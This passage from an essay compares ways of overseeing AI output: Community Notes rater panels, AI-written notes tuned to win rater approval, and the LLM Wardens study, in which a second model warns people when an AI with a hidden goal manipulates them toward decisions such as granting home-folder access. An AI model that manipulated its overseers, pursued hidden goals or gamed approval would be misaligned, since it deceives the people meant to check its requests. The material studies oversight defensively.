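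Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who had rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between people's ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers interpret this drop as strategic conformity, in which people rate notes to match what they expect the panel to decide.

The same figures could mean that people had become fairer, as X wanted. The shift also coincided with other changes. Elon Musk bought the company that autumn, and in November it began showing successful notes to everyone. But the incentive to conform is real whatever caused the shift. A company that judged its reviewers by how often they agreed with the panel's final decision would reward them for guessing each other's votes, and could lose the disagreement it had hired them for.

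### When an AI writes and a mixed panel judges

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting AI models write notes while only humans rated them, and using the ratings to improve the models. X accepted the first AI writer that September. This puts a politically mixed human panel in much the same position as an overseer, since it must accept or reject text that an AI wrote to win its approval.

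AI writers were soon writing many of the notes. In an early count by the Tow Center, a journalism research group, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

The table compares how AI and human notes fared in two studies, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* and Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

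| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published, all subjects (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Published, political subjects (R Street Institute) | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Rated not helpful overall (R Street Institute) | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Published, one AI writer and humans on the same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first three rows may make the AI writers look better than they were, because they could write only about posts that users had already flagged, while humans could write about any post. The last row probably understates how much raters liked the AI notes, because those notes usually appeared later than the human ones and got fewer ratings (a median of 22 compared with 51), which the algorithm penalises.

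Li and Bakker compared 108,169 individual ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

This is roughly what the single-overseer claim predicts, since most models lean left and the raters furthest from them were the least likely to approve of AI notes. But X labels notes written by AI, so right-leaning raters may have been reacting to the label. The study also doesn't show whether the AI notes they disliked were worse than the rest, so these raters could have been stricter without being better at telling good notes from bad ones.

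AI writers learn to write notes that the panel will rate as helpful, and the most productive one, Community Writer, is designed to do so. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes and built the system, say they trained one of its models on what raters had previously found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will like a draft, and a further check compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks the ratings from each viewpoint group every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. If a note hasn't succeeded after one or three hours, the system may submit a revised one.

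X also lets AI writers submit more notes as their net success rate rises, from 50 a day at 10% to 500 a day at 20%. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of the ratings.

A software company would be alarmed to find its agent doing this with approval requests, because the practice could easily turn into judge hacking. But a mixed panel limits the ways an AI can please it, because flattering one side doesn't help. Li and Bakker found that raters were less likely to call the AI's notes argumentative or biased than the human writers' notes, and more likely to praise their sources. An independent rating service also judged the AI's sources more reliable, so the improvement wasn't only in tone.

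These studies measured approval and source quality, not whether the AI's notes were true. A calm, well-sourced note can still be wrong in ways neither side notices. The raters' most distinctive complaint was that AI notes were unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street Institute found this complaint in half of the unfavourable ratings of AI notes.

Asking the panel to help improve the text has worked less well. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision raised the notes' scores, but that X published only 1.8% of them. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back for the second. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints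 were followed by smaller improvements. That result rests on 285 revisions and doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that members far from the centre may be more useful for vetoing a proposal than for improving it.

### Was it the political balance?

*Birdwatch* reports that the Community Notes algorithm did better than the alternatives tested at informing readers and finding notes with broad appeal. This supports looking for agreement between opponents, but the tests measured readers' reactions rather than the accuracy of the notes. Community Notes also combines political balance with many raters, cited sources and a strict threshold, so its results don't show how much the balance contributes.

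*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) used millions of Wikipedia edits to compare politically mixed teams of editors with teams whose members leaned the same way. It covered articles on politics, social issues and science, and estimated each editor's politics from how much they contributed to liberal and conservative articles. Mixed teams produced better articles, most clearly on politics but also on science. They also debated content at greater length and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

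Balance may well have helped here, since having to answer an opponent seems to improve people's work, as it may have done in mixed juries. But the editors chose which articles to edit, so a prominent article might have attracted both a wider range of editors and more careful work. Statistical adjustments can't completely rule that out.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary people's ratings of news articles with those of professional fact-checkers. Three fact-checkers researched 207 articles, while 1,128 Americans judged articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

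Averaging better explains the group's agreement with the fact-checkers, because one person's careless or eccentric ratings matter little in a group. Political balance probably wasn't the reason, since Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, and a group of only Democrats might have matched them at least as well. But if the fact-checkers lean left, as some critics allege, the comparison would be unfair to Republicans, and balance would protect against a slant that this experiment couldn't detect.

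The Wikipedia result is more encouraging for the software company than the fact-checking result, because it suggests that people who disagree do better work when they have to argue over the same text. The fact-checking experiment would support using any group of independent reviewers. Neither study included a persuader trying to mislead the group.

### A second model instead of a panel

Panels of this size take too much time for any company to use one for each approval request. The R Street Institute counts 908 ratings for every human-written note that X publishes. At its estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is about 23 hours of volunteers' time. An AI-written note takes 304 ratings, or nearly eight hours.

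In May 2026, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues) tested a much cheaper protection called a warden, a second AI model that reads a person's conversation with an AI system as it happens. When the warden detects manipulation, it sends the person a private warning with a suggestion. It can't block anything, and the person still makes the decision.

The experiment had 120 participants, half of whom had a warden. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files a coding agent could access, where to invest, and which business plan to present. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's entire home folder. In the other two, it was honestly helpful.

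The AI with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was smallest for hiring, at 19 percentage points, and that result could be due to chance. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help, and the share who made the right decision with a helpful AI fell by 8.6 percentage points.

Suppose following a manipulative AI did as much harm as refusing an honest one. The warden would then be worthwhile if at least one request in five was manipulative. If only one in a hundred were, following a manipulative AI would have to do about 24 times as much harm as refusing an honest one to justify the warden.

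The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model played the person. These allow a rough check on discernment if a good decision with an honest AI counts as a hit and a decision the manipulative AI wanted counts as a false alarm. Without a warden, the adjusted hit and false-alarm rates were 93.0% and 32.2%, which gives a d′ of 1.9. With a warden, they were 82.3% and 7.4%, which gives a d′ of 2.4. So the warden made the simulated people more discerning as well as stricter. However, they followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did.

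In simulations, the manipulative AI's success rate was 23 percentage points higher when the warden could only signal a risk without explaining it. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical also helped, but less than several wardens did. Weak wardens gave most of the protection that strong ones did. A warden no more capable than the person it advised cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%.

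The warden succeeded without a distant worldview. In the experiment with real people, both it and the manipulative AI were Google models, and the warden was the older and weaker of the two. Having a different task from the manipulator and nothing to gain from the decision seems to have been enough, although that experiment didn't test whether a warden from another developer would have done better.

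A warden and a mixed panel protect against different failures. The warden helps one person during the persuasion by looking for tactics such as guilt, false urgency and repeated pressure. The panel judges the proposal itself, so it can catch an honest mistake or a drawback that one reviewer would have missed. If the agent rephrased its request each time Dana hesitated, a warden could point that out. If the agent calmly but wrongly told her that nobody used the logs, the warden might have no tactic to notice, but a panel member from customer support who searches those logs every morning would refuse.
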